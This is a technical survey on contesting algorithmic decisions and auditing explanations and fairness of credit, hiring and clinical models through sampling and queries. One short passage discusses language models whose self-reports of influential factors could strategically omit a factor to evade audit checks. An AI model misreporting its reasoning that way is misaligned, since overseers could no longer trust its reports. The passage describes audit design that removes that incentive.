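**Predictive multiplicity.** The provider would train a random sample of alternative models by the same process and report how many would have approved the applicant. Suppose 30 out of 100 approve her and 70 refuse. The 70 are wrong if she should be approved, and the 30 are wrong if she should be refused, so a model picked at random from this process has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

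This is evidence that luck may have played a part in the refusal, but it is weaker than it first appears, because the 30% describes the training process rather than the decision she received. If refusing her was correct, only models the lender never used made an error. The figure may still be a good reason for a human to review her case, but the provider has to train the extra models to get it.

If a lender recorded missed payments for someone who always paid on time, correcting the record could reverse the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting recipients see their recorded data and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. If the model approves the corrected input, the lender can reject the complaint only by doubting its own model.

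Explanations can help people find such errors, but not reliably. If a rejected applicant with a perfect payment record is told that a clean record would have got her approved, she knows that the data are wrong. She would not learn this from a letter that mentioned only her postcode. Huang and Grote discuss a mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income, and conclude that the bank should ask her to confirm the data. That takes less work and catches every error that she can recognise. In the EU she can also demand a copy of her personal data, whatever explanation she receives.

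**Overruling evidence.** The model may have left out a relevant fact. For example, a student accused of cheating could produce earlier drafts and a version history that the detection program did not use. Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of such evidence with a theorem that basing decisions on more evidence does not increase errors on average, if the decision-maker estimates the probabilities perfectly.

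The theorem holds for a threshold of 50% but can fail at others. Suppose a lender requires a repayment probability above 90% and has 100 applicants at 94%. It approves them all, and six default. New evidence then shows that 50 are certain to repay and the other 50 have a probability of 88%. The lender now refuses the second group, although 44 of them would have repaid, so wrong decisions rise from 6 to 44. A cautious lender may accept this because it considers a default much worse than a lost customer. Applicants will also tend to submit only evidence in their favour. The case for hearing the student remains strong, but it depends on the quality of her evidence rather than on a general guarantee.

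Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all this evidence. The argument is strongest for correcting inaccurate data and for overruling evidence, which Article 22 supports by letting people express their point of view. A right to run the model is less certain, although the Court of Justice suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. A right to figures on predictive multiplicity looks doubtful in Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice has since held that the GDPR gives no right to information about a scoring model's scientific soundness.

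### When a counterfactual is enough

A correct counterfactual reports the model's actual output for a changed input, whereas LIME approximates the model with a linear formula that may fit badly. This difference matters because some writers consider post-hoc explanations useless for contesting decisions. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation challenges an approximation of the model and not the model itself. This is a fair objection to LIME, but it does not apply to a correct counterfactual.

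Huang and Grote make the best case for counterfactuals by setting a lower standard of proof. They consider a decision contestable if the recipient has enough information to show a serious possibility of error and trigger a review, even if she cannot prove that the provider must reverse it. By this standard, the German Credit applicant who would have been approved for a slightly larger loan has good grounds to request a review.

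A counterfactual can be much stronger evidence when the complaint is discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that the same application would have succeeded had he been white, he does not need to infer anything about other candidates or his future performance, because the dependence on race is itself the ground for complaint. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside, so their theorems do not count against this use.

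Such a counterfactual may establish what this applicant needs to show even if it reveals nothing about how the model treats anyone else. It is therefore also an exception to Günther and colleagues' view that an explanation must be informative, in their sense, to be useful.

Recipients often need facts beyond the explanation. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that the result reflected his illness and that the illness did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs that supported this, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have no such evidence.

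The recipient also needs the right counterfactual. Huang and Grote argue that she should be able to rely on any change to an inadmissible feature that would have reversed the decision, even if it is not the smallest such change. In the credit model, the applicant could then object to the use of her postcode even if the lender preferred to discuss her payment record. Whether the postcode is inadmissible is a legal question, and it might be inadmissible if, for example, it stood in for race.

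A provider cannot show that a decision doesn't depend on sensitive features by testing each one separately. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were different. With five yes/no features there are 31 combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

Huang and Grote therefore propose that recipients choose for themselves which changes to test and query the model several times, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Behm could then have asked about the personality test, and the provider could not have decided which true counterfactual he saw. But each answer reveals something about the model, and possibly about the people in its training data, so Huang and Grote accept that the number of queries would have to be limited.

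## Whether outsiders can check an explanation

Everything so far has assumed an honest provider, but providers can issue misleading explanations. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that a recipient cannot detect the deception from a single explanation and shows that comparing several is unlikely to expose it in practice.

A regulator or an organisation that collects many people's letters can compare the rule in one letter with the decisions other people received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how many cases this requires.

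### What the auditor measures

The framework covers explanations that pair a region with a simple rule. Suppose the lender in the small credit model sends out these four explanations.

| Recipients | Explanation | Share of population in the region | Local loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, missed payments | "We refuse everyone with missed payments" | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Refused, clean record | "We refuse everyone without a steady income" | 1/2 | 0 |
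| Approved, postcode A | "We approve everyone with a steady income in postcode A" | 1/4 | 0 |
| Approved, other postcodes | "We approve everyone with a steady income and a clean record" | 1/4 | 0 |

The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

local loss = P(rule's label for z ≠ f(z), given that z is in the region)

where f(z) is the model's label for person z. The missed-payments rule is inaccurate because the lender approves one of the four kinds of applicant with missed payments, those with a steady income and an address in postcode A.

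To judge all the explanations together, the auditor chooses a threshold γ and estimates the explainability loss, which is the share of the population whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ. Three of the eight kinds of applicant receive the missed-payments rule, so the explainability loss here is 3/8 for any γ up to 1/4, and 0 for any higher γ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this measure to the average local loss because an average could not distinguish a provider whose explanations are all slightly inaccurate from one that gives a small group worthless explanations.

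The locality is the share of the population in the smallest region, here 1/4. A low loss means little unless the auditor also knows the locality. If a region contains only the applicant herself, the local loss is always 0, but the explanation is uninformative in Günther and colleagues' sense. If the region contains everyone, an accurate rule would have to replace the whole model.

The auditor receives n people drawn at random from the population, with each person's decision and explanation, and cannot submit anyone else. In the credit model, a small sample is enough to show that the missed-payments rule has exceptions. One applicant in eight was approved despite missed payments, so a random sample of 20 has about a 93% chance (1 − (7/8)²⁰) of including at least one.

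### How many cases an audit needs

The auditor has to estimate L(γ), the explainability loss at threshold γ, within two margins. The margin ε₁ allows for explanations whose local loss is too close to γ to classify, and ε₂ is the permitted error in the final share. The estimate must lie between L(γ(1 + ε₁)) − ε₂ and L(γ(1 − ε₁)) + ε₂.

**The lower bound.** Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditing procedure and every locality λ, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the procedure fails with a probability of at least 1/3 if the number of cases is at most

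c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where ε is the larger of the two margins and c₀ and c₁ are constants. The theorem has four conditions:

- Both margins are below 1/48.
- The threshold γ is below 1/3.
- The locality λ is below ε₂².
- The population is "non-degenerate", which means that for any possible applicant, there is at least one feature, such as exact income, whose value she shares with a negligible part of the population.

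The credit model violates the last condition because all its features are yes/no. Every region therefore covers at least an eighth of the population, which made the audit easy.

For small margins the exponent is close to 1, so the number of cases grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. The number also depends on the constants, which are c₀ = 1/2592 and c₁ = 8 in the proof. With margins of 0.01, the formula gives about 12,800 cases for a locality of one in a million, and 7.4 million for one in a billion. In both examples, one divided by the locality is roughly 100 times the number that the theorem proves necessary.

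**The upper bound.** For any model, population and explanations with locality λ, there is a procedure that succeeds with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. The auditor

1. sets aside a first group of people whose explanations to check,
2. finds, for each of them, everyone in the rest of the sample who falls inside the region,
3. calculates the share of those people whose decisions contradict the rule, provided there are enough of them, and
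4. reports how many of the checked explanations exceed the threshold γ.

The factor 1/λ arises because, on average, only a share λ of the sample falls inside the smallest region. As the margins shrink, the number of cases comes to depend on locality in the same way in both bounds, though it still depends differently on the margins.

### Why evidence from many regions does not add up

An auditor with only one or two people per region can fail even when combining weak evidence from thousands of regions, and the proof of the lower bound shows why.

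Suppose all regions are equally large and every explanation is simply "we approve everyone in this region". The local loss is then the share of refusals in the region. Consider two possible models:

| | Local losses across the regions | Explainability loss at γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1 in two thirds, 0.4 in one third | 1/3 |
| Model 2 | 0 in one third, 0.3 in two thirds | 2/3 |

The lender refuses a random person with probability 0.2 under both models. For two people from the same region, the probability that the lender refused both is the average of the squared losses. This is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.16)/3 = 0.06 under Model 1 and (0 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06 under Model 2. Any pattern of decisions is therefore equally likely under both models as long as no region contributes more than two people, however many regions the sample covers. A third person from the same region would help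 the auditor distinguish the models, because the probability of three refusals is 0.022 under Model 1 and 0.018 under Model 2.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct longer lists of losses that the auditor cannot tell apart even with many people per region, up to a number proportional to 1/ε. They then show that a sample smaller than the lower bound is unlikely to put that many people in any one region.

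This also explains the exponent in the formula. With 1/λ regions of equal size, some region is likely to contain two people once the sample reaches about λ^(−1/2), as in the birthday problem. Getting k people in one region takes a sample of about λ^(−(1 − 1/k)). Smaller margins require a larger k, so 1 − 1/k approaches 1.

### An accurate explanation that covers almost nobody

An audit is impractical only if the regions are very small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which an accurate explanation cannot have a large region. The model uses d numerical features, so each person is a point in d-dimensional space. The population is split equally among three concentric spheres. The middle sphere has a radius of 1, the inner one is slightly smaller and the outer one slightly larger. The model refuses everyone on the middle sphere and approves everyone else.

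As with LIME and gradients, an explanation is a ball containing the person and a flat boundary, with approvals on one side and refusals on the other. The two researchers prove that if d is at least 5, every such explanation for a person on the outer sphere either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. This limit is 3⁻⁹, or 1 person in 19,683, for d = 10, and 3⁻¹⁹, or 1 in about 1.16 billion, for d = 20.

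Accurate explanations cover so few people because the spheres are curved. We can pair each person on the middle sphere with the person directly above her on the outer sphere. The model refuses one and approves the other, so the rule is right about both only if its flat boundary passes between them. In a wide patch, the spheres curve away from any flat boundary, so the boundary can separate at most a third of the pairs. The rule is wrong about at least one person in each remaining pair, or at least a third of everyone in the patch. A large ball always contains such a patch, formed by the middle sphere and one of its neighbours, with at least half the people in the ball. The local loss is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

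The example is extreme because the spheres are so close together. With ten features, the outer sphere's radius is only one part in 358,400 larger than the middle one's. Few lenders would want a model whose decisions flip twice over such a short distance, and a smoother model may allow accurate explanations with much larger regions. The theorem proves that tiny regions can be unavoidable, but not that they are typical.

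### How far the result reaches

The lower bound is a worst-case result. For any auditing procedure, there is some model and set of explanations on which the procedure fails, but a particular bank's model need not be such a case.

Estimating the explainability loss is harder than determining whether the explanations are wrong on average. In a sample of n people, the auditor can compare each person's explanation with the decisions about the other n − 1. If every explanation's region covers a share λ of the population, about n(n − 1)λ of these comparisons involve someone inside the region and so test the explanation. At a locality of 1 in 19,683, a sample of 450 people provides about ten such tests. If a provider claims that its rules are 95% accurate and five of the ten tests contradict them, chance is an unlikely explanation.

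Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that in complex, high-dimensional settings, users cannot verify that explanations are not completely made up. This seems too pessimistic for ten features, where several hundred recipients could often expose such explanations, but it is much more convincing for more features. In the three-sphere example, ten tests would require about 108,000 people with 20 features and 1.5 trillion with 50.

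The framework assumes a random sample of the population, but groups that pool their letters may consist only of refused applicants, especially under the German rulings on credit scores. Such a group could never refute the rule "We refuse everyone with missed payments", because only approved applicants who missed payments contradict it. The auditor therefore needs the features and decisions of approved applicants, but not their explanations.

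**Anchors on tables.** An explanation with few conditions can apply to a large region even if the model uses many features. If each condition holds for half the population, independently of the others, then a rule with three conditions covers an eighth of the population, whether the model uses 10 features or 300. A rule with 20 such conditions would cover fewer than one person in a million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that outsiders can audit anchors on tables with few features.

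*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) gives two anchors for the same man in an earnings dataset, whom the model predicted to earn at most $50,000. The anchor with a required precision of 50% applied to 7,438 test records, and the model made the same prediction for 95% of them. Raising the required precision to 95% added conditions, so the anchor applied to only 1,690 records, 98% of which had the same prediction. Even 1,690 random records are enough to estimate a local loss to within about 3.3 percentage points with 95% confidence.

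For images, by contrast, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect extremely small regions. The anchors method tests an image by superimposing parts of it on other images, and the resulting images don't resemble any in the real population. A rule about individual pixels is also unlikely to fit any other natural photograph. They base this on published examples, not on measurements of locality.

**Explanations without a stated region.** An auditor cannot calculate the local loss of a SHAP explanation, because it specifies neither a region nor a rule. LIME and gradients imply a region, but a letter that lists only coefficients omits its size. A counterfactual fits the framework more easily if the provider claims it is the closest one. As Dasgupta and colleagues point out, an auditor can then treat everyone nearer to the recipient as the region and test whether they get the same decision as she did.

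**Small regions that affect few people.** Locality depends only on the smallest region, even if hardly anyone receives an explanation that narrow. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account by studying how many random cases it takes to predict the average label in each person's region. For an anchor, which assigns everyone in the region the same label, the local loss follows directly from this average.

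The required sample depends on two quantities closely related to the independence number, which is the size of the largest group of people none of whom falls in another's region. Many small, separate regions make this number large, so the result supports the earlier negative one. But errors about a few tiny regions barely affect the average error that Bressan and colleagues want to limit. If the independence number is 100, for example, at most 2% of the population can have regions that cover less than one person in 10,000.

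They also prove that for some systems of regions, no fixed sample size works for every population, even if the auditor knows exactly how the model decides each case. The average label depends on who is in the region as well as on the model, so an auditor with full access to the model may still need data about the population.

### Auditors who can choose the inputs

An auditor with query access does not have to wait for random people to fall inside a region. Suppose the auditor draws N people from the region, submits them to the model and calculates the share whose labels contradict the rule. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far this share is likely to be from the true local loss:

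P(error > t) ≤ 2 × exp(−2Nt²)

For an error of at most t = 0.05 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be no more than 0.05. This gives

N ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689/0.005 = 737.8

so the auditor needs 738 queries. The usual normal approximation gives about 385, but Hoeffding's inequality holds exactly for any sample size and any local loss. Neither the number of features nor the locality appears in the formula. The table compares this with an auditor who has to wait for 738 random cases to fall inside the largest possible region of an accurate explanation in the three-sphere example.

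| Features | Largest region | Random cases needed, on average | Queries if the auditor can choose inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | about 60,000 | 738 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 14.5 million | 738 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | 858 billion | 738 |

Checking one explanation takes 738 queries, so the 7,680 queries in the Italian car-insurance audit would have been enough to check ten. To estimate the explainability loss, the auditor also needs a random sample of explanations. A sample of 738 explanations would give the share whose local loss is above the threshold to within five percentage points. Estimating all 738 local losses with 95% confidence that none is off by more than 0.05 takes 2,059 queries per explanation, or about 1.5 million in total.

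The provider also has to state the region, accept hundreds of invented applicants from it, keep the model unchanged during the test, and treat the test cases like real ones. Labels are sufficient, but the auditor must draw applicants in proportion to how often they occur in the population, which requires population data.

If the region is tiny, such data may not exist. If it covers one person in 1.16 billion, the applicant would probably be the only person in a country the size of Germany who falls inside it. The auditor would have to invent everyone else, so the 738 labels would show how the model treats hypothetical people. Testing the model on them can still reveal a false rule, but it estimates a different quantity from the local loss that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define.

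Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use the same inequality to check attributions, for which no region is available. They hide all but the features that the explanation ranks as most important, then reveal a few more at random and measure how often the prediction stays the same. In one image, the model recognised a loggerhead turtle from the parts that LIME selected alone, but revealing three more parts changed its prediction to a coral reef. This test also takes 738 queries for the same accuracy and confidence, and works only if the interface accepts inputs with hidden features.

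An auditor can also search for the missing region. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that looks for the largest box around a person's data point in which her explanation is accurate enough at every point. The program queries points in a box and tries a larger one if the explanation is accurate enough at all of them. Otherwise, it tries a smaller one.

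Accuracy at every point is a stricter requirement than a low local loss, and no finite number of queries can confirm it for an arbitrary model. If the explanation fails in one ten-thousandth of the box, 1,000 uniformly random queries will miss the failure about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it requires about 30,000. Dhurandhar and colleagues reduce the number needed in practice by concentrating queries near the points where the explanation fits worst.

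### Comparing people with identical explanations

Dasgupta and colleagues studied an auditor who sees random cases two years before Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg did. They defined two measures of faithfulness. Consistency is the probability that another person with the same explanation received the same decision. Sufficiency is the probability that another person to whom the explanation applies received the same decision, whatever explanation that person was given. For a rule that assigns one label to the whole region, sufficiency is 1 minus the local loss.

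Consistency and sufficiency differ for the missed-payments rule. The lender sends this explanation only to people it has refused, so everyone who receives it got the same decision and its consistency is 1. A group that only compared identical letters would therefore find nothing wrong. But the rule also applies to the approved applicants with missed payments, so its sufficiency is 3/4.

An auditor can measure consistency without knowing the region, but the same explanation has to occur more than once. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a sample proportional to the number of distinct explanations is enough. In one experiment, they used decision trees as both model and explanation, so the true consistency was 1. For a tree with 2,048 possible explanations, their estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 cases.

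If every explanation is unique, no method can estimate consistency or sufficiency from a finite sample. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two sets of explanations that look identical in every finite sample, although both measures are 1 for one set and 0.5 for the other.

SHAP comes close to this situation because its values are long decimals that rarely repeat. In theory, SHAP is perfectly consistent, because two people with identical values have the same total, and so the same score and label. But on the earnings dataset, the estimated consistency was only 0.02, because almost nobody shared an explanation. Rounding the values to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95. On a chess dataset, the same rounding left the estimate at 0, and keeping only the sign of each value raised it to 0.33.

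Even perfect consistency is weak evidence that SHAP values are correct. The refused applicant's true values include −0.10 for missed payments and −0.075 for postcode. If the lender reported −0.175 for missed payments and 0 for postcode, the total would be the same. A lender that always moved the postcode's share to missed payments would pass the consistency check while completely hiding the postcode's role.

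The results also depend on whom the auditor samples. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the earnings data into two populations with different proportions of high earners, anchors had the highest consistency in one (0.93) and SHAP had the highest in the other (0.89). A provider's test results on its training data may therefore not hold for people who apply later.

### What a passed check leaves open

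Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider a low explainability loss necessary but not sufficient for trusting a provider. One reason is that an auditor who tolerates local losses below 0.3 would accept the missed-payments rule, even though its only errors concern the people whose outcome depended on the postcode. A lower threshold would reject this rule, but also honest explanations that simplify a complicated model.

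An accurate rule can also describe a model that discriminates, and cryptographic proofs have the same limitation. *ExpProof* (2025) can guarantee that a provider computed an explanation correctly on a confidential model, but not that the model is free of manipulation.

Auditors also disagree about what to measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test checks whether the model's score stays high when only the features named in the explanation are kept, and another checks whether the score falls when those features are removed.

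Suppose a CV filter awards 0.8 points if an applicant mentions a forklift licence, warehouse experience or both, and another 0.15 for evening availability. A CV that mentions all three gets 0.95. An explanation that names only the licence does better on the first test, because a CV with only the licence gets 0.8 and one with only evening availability gets 0.15. An explanation that names only evening availability does better on the second test. Removing evening availability lowers the score to 0.8, while removing the licence changes nothing because the CV still mentions warehouse experience.

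Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation should determine how it is tested. They apply this to a US bank's proposed method for selecting the reasons in refusal notices and find that the legal setting justifies some of the method's choices but leaves others open. A regulator that only requires explanations to be faithful therefore leaves the provider free to pick a test that its explanations pass.

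The auditor also has to decide which features to test. If the lender's letter mentions only payments and the auditor varies only payments, the audit will miss any influence of the postcode. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines this problem for language models that report which factors influenced their answers. If the choice of checks depends entirely on the report, leaving out a factor can be advantageous. Choosing a small share of the checks independently of the report removes that incentive without increasing the total number of checks. In the credit model, the auditor would sometimes vary the postcode even though no letter had mentioned it.

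## What can be established by querying a deployed system

An auditor who can submit inputs can find out whether a feature affects decisions and how differently the model treats two groups, without relying on the provider's explanations. The number of queries needed depends mainly on how rare the effect is and how precise the answer has to be.

### Changing one feature

In the simplest test, the auditor submits two applications that differ in a single feature. *XAudit*, by Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, calls such a pair responsive if the model labels the two applications differently. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, one responsive pair proves that decisions depend on the feature for at least some applicants. Unresponsive pairs prove that decisions never depend on the feature only if the auditor has tested every possible pair.

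In the small credit model, four pairs of inputs differ only in postcode. The label changes in one pair and the score changes in two. An auditor who draws pairs at random with replacement has at least a 95% chance of finding a changed label within 11 draws and a changed score within five. For the label, the chance of missing the change in all 11 draws is (3/4)¹¹, or about 0.04.

A long run of unresponsive pairs limits how common the effect can be. Suppose that changing the postcode would alter the label in a share p of all pairs. The probability that n random pairs all stay unchanged is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any p for which this probability is below 0.05. The largest p that remains is

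p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 pairs, which take 6,000 queries, p is 0.000998, so the postcode changes the label in fewer than 0.1% of pairs. Among a million applicants, that could still be nearly 1,000 people.

This limit holds only for the population from which the auditor drew the pairs. An auditor who only wants to prove dependence can instead search among borderline applicants, whose labels are easiest to change. But pairs chosen this way do not show how common the effect is.

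Live systems can give different answers to identical queries. The auditor therefore also has to submit control pairs of identical queries, as Rondina and colleagues did on the Italian car-insurance site, and check whether the answers differ more often or by larger amounts in the test pairs than in the control pairs.

### Comparing two groups

A regulator may also want to know how approval rates differ between two groups. *P2NIA* (2025) lists this difference, called the demographic parity gap, among the most studied measures of group fairness. Suppose an auditor submits 400 random applications from each group, and the lender approves 60% of the first and 50% of the second. The estimated gap is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of

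√(0.6 × 0.4/400 + 0.5 × 0.5/400) = 0.035

The 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.035, or about 7 points, so the true gap is probably between 3 and 17 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so reducing it to one point would take about 19,000 queries per group.

If group membership is itself an input, the auditor can use the 800 queries more efficiently by submitting 400 applications twice, changing only the group. Suppose 40 of them pass for the first group and fail for the second, and none do the reverse. The gap is again 10 points, but the margin of error is only about 3, because both versions of each application share all other features. However, this design measures the direct effect of the group feature, not the gap between real groups, whose members also differ in other ways.

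According to *P2NIA*, outside auditors are unlikely to know the distribution of the provider's training data, so they have to choose their own queries. The choice can determine the result. In this table, the credit model stays the same, but the gap between postcode A and elsewhere ranges from 0 to 40 points depending on the test population.

| Test population | Approved in postcode A | Approved elsewhere | Gap |
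|---|---|---|---|
| Half have a steady income, half a clean record | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 80% have a steady income, half a clean record | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| All have a steady income, 90% a clean record | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| Nobody has a steady income | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

An auditor should therefore state whom the test applications represent. If the test population differs from the provider's real applicants, the provider can reasonably object to a finding of a large gap, and a small gap is no defence.

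**Proxies.** A model can treat groups differently without using group membership if it uses a feature correlated with membership. Suppose the credit model's applicants belong to two ethnic groups, and 80% of the first group but 20% of the second live in postcode A. Income and payment records are the same in both groups. The lender approves 45% of the first group and 30% of the second. Changing an applicant's ethnicity would not change the decision, because the model does not use it.

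The same two approval rates can have another cause. If half of each group lives in postcode A, but 60% of the first group and 40% of the second have a steady income, the lender again approves 45% and 30%. The auditor can tell these cases apart by comparing approval rates among applicants with a steady income. In the first case the rates are 90% and 60%, and in the second they are both 75%. Whether the lender may rely on income despite its effect on the groups is a legal question that the auditor cannot answer with more queries.

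The choice of statistical method can also change an audit's result. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* reports an analysis of premiums by postcode at 34 insurance companies in Illinois. The analysis found no evidence of proxy discrimination at any company when it used the common formula for standard errors, but a statistically significant effect at all 34 when it used a corrected formula. Because the data were neighbourhood averages with inferred demographics, the analysis is better evidence that the formula matters than that the insurers discriminated.

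### Choosing queries that narrow the answer

Random sampling ignores anything the auditor knows about the model. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, began the theoretical study of auditors who estimate a group gap by choosing each query based on earlier answers. Their auditor knows what kind of model the company uses, such as a linear formula, but not which one. It tracks all models of that kind that fit the answers so far and calculates the smallest and largest gap among them. Once these are at most 2ε apart, it reports the midpoint, which is within ε of the true gap.

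The credit model labels applicants using three yes/no features, written as (income, payments, postcode). Suppose the auditor knows only that a "yes" on any feature never counts against an applicant. Four answers from the model are then enough to determine the labels for all eight possible applicants.

| Query | Answer | Labels that follow from it | Possible gap between postcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
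| (1, 0, 0) | refuse | (0, 0, 0): refuse | 0 to 100 points |
| (0, 1, 1) | refuse | (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1): refuse | 0 to 50 points |
| (1, 0, 1) | approve | (1, 1, 1): approve | 25 to 50 points |
| (1, 1, 0) | approve | none | 25 points |

An auditor who could accept an error of 12.5 points would stop after the third query and report 37.5.

Yan and Zhang describe a rule for choosing queries that no deterministic procedure can beat in the worst case. They prove that even approximating the number of queries it needs is computationally intractable, so they also give a practical randomised version. For linear models with d features, normally distributed populations and an allowed error of ε, they show that the number of queries needed grows with d or 1/ε², whichever is smaller, apart from logarithmic factors. If a model has 20 features and the auditor wants an error below one percentage point,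 1/ε² is 10,000, so knowing that the model is linear can greatly reduce the number of queries.

Knowing the kind of model may not help an auditor if that kind is very flexible. Flexibility is measured here by the VC dimension, the largest number of people to whom models of that kind could assign every possible combination of labels. If it is far above 1/ε², random sampling is close to the best possible method for some populations and models. Auditors of commercial systems often do not know what kind of model they are querying.

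Later work has tried to avoid learning the whole model. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024) breaks a model into components that involve different sets of features, and concentrates on the large components that include the protected attribute. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, learn a function that compares how the model treats members of different groups. They derive upper and lower limits on the number of queries needed to learn it. This resolves a question that Yan and Zhang left open for two groups, and Ajarra and Basu extend the result to any number of groups. Auditors can also use the comparisons to identify which parts of the population account for the gap in treatment. The comparisons reveal less of the model, which could make providers more willing to answer queries.

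*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach to language models. Yan and Zhang's method needs a substitute model that closely mimics the audited one, and in the 2026 experiments the substitute became reliable only after about 500 to 750 queries. Hartmann and colleagues instead train two small language models that both roughly fit the known answers, one with the largest possible gap between groups and one with the smallest. They then query the audited model with the texts on which the two models' outputs differ most.

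The gap here is a difference in ranking accuracy, the probability that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The researchers had deliberately made the audited model biased. On a pool of about 50,000 online comments, the method reached an average error of 0.02 after 144 queries, whereas random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. In a second test, GPT-4.1-mini predicted people's occupations from biographies, and the method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748.

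These savings may be smaller in practice. To reach an error of 0.05, the second test took 148 queries instead of 212, but that error is larger than the gap the researchers were measuring. They also counted queries until the average error over 20 runs fell below the target, and a real auditor could not observe that error. The method also requires the correct answer for every text in the pool. An auditor of a lender would need to know whether each applicant would repay, including those the lender refused.

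### Whether explanations save queries

*XAudit* examines whether returning an explanation with each answer helps an auditor determine if a model uses a particular feature. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature until one pair is responsive, meaning that the model gives its two inputs different outputs. If at least a fraction ε of pairs are responsive, it takes about (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) pairs to find one with probability 1 − δ.

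| Model and explanation | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Any model, no explanation | proportional to (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) |
| Linear, closest counterfactual | 1 |
| Linear, anchor | proportional to d × ln(1/ε), as without anchors |
| Decision tree, path to the decision | proportional to the number of nodes |

**Counterfactuals.** If a model is linear, one applicant's closest counterfactual reveals every feature the model uses. A linear model approves applicants on one side of a flat boundary, and the shortest route from an applicant to that boundary is perpendicular to it. The closest counterfactual therefore changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If the model multiplies income by 3, savings by 4 and age by 0, the counterfactual changes income and savings in the ratio 3 to 4 and does not change age.

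The proof depends on measuring distance in a straight line. Wachter and colleagues recommended a distance for explanations that adds up the changes in each feature. Under that distance, the closest counterfactual for a linear model usually changes only one feature, the one that reaches the boundary over the shortest distance. That counterfactual would not show whether the other features matter. The result also fails for the small credit model, which is not linear. A counterfactual that corrects the refused applicant's payment record leaves the postcode unchanged, although the model uses the postcode.

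**Anchors.** For a linear model whose boundary passes through the origin, multiplying all of an applicant's features by the same positive number never changes the label. A truthful anchor might cover only these multiples, in which case the auditor would learn nothing beyond the label. More typical anchors help. In an experiment on earnings data, an auditor who used box-shaped anchors around the query estimated the model's weights more accurately with fewer than half as many queries.

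**Decision paths.** For a decision tree, the provider can list the questions that led to the decision. If none of them involves the feature of interest, the auditor changes the answer to one so that the next query follows a different branch. In the worst case the auditor has to explore the whole tree, but Yadav and colleagues found the feature much sooner in practice. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs for their deepest trees.

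| Data | Feature | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | Gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default | Sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover | Type of wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

Finding a test on a feature in a decision tree doesn't quite prove that the feature affects decisions, because both branches may lead to the same label. The auditor should still look for two inputs that differ only in that feature and receive different labels, and the path through the tree shows where to look.

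Explanations no longer reduce the number of queries needed if the provider may be lying about them. By Hoeffding's inequality, an auditor needs 18,445 queries to estimate an anchor's precision to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If a feature changes the label in 1% of pairs, testing 299 random pairs (598 queries) gives the auditor a 95% chance of detecting it. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring anchors and testing pairs directly when the provider is likely to lie.

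### A blinded test with planted flaws

The theoretical results cover simple models and a single suspected feature. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether an auditor could find faults in more realistic models without knowing where to look. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, using 25 facts about each patient from a large clinical trial. The models included logistic regressions, boosted decision trees and neural networks. From each one they made three flawed copies:

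- One predicted too low a risk for a particular subgroup of patients.
- One reversed the effect of an established risk factor.
- One had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

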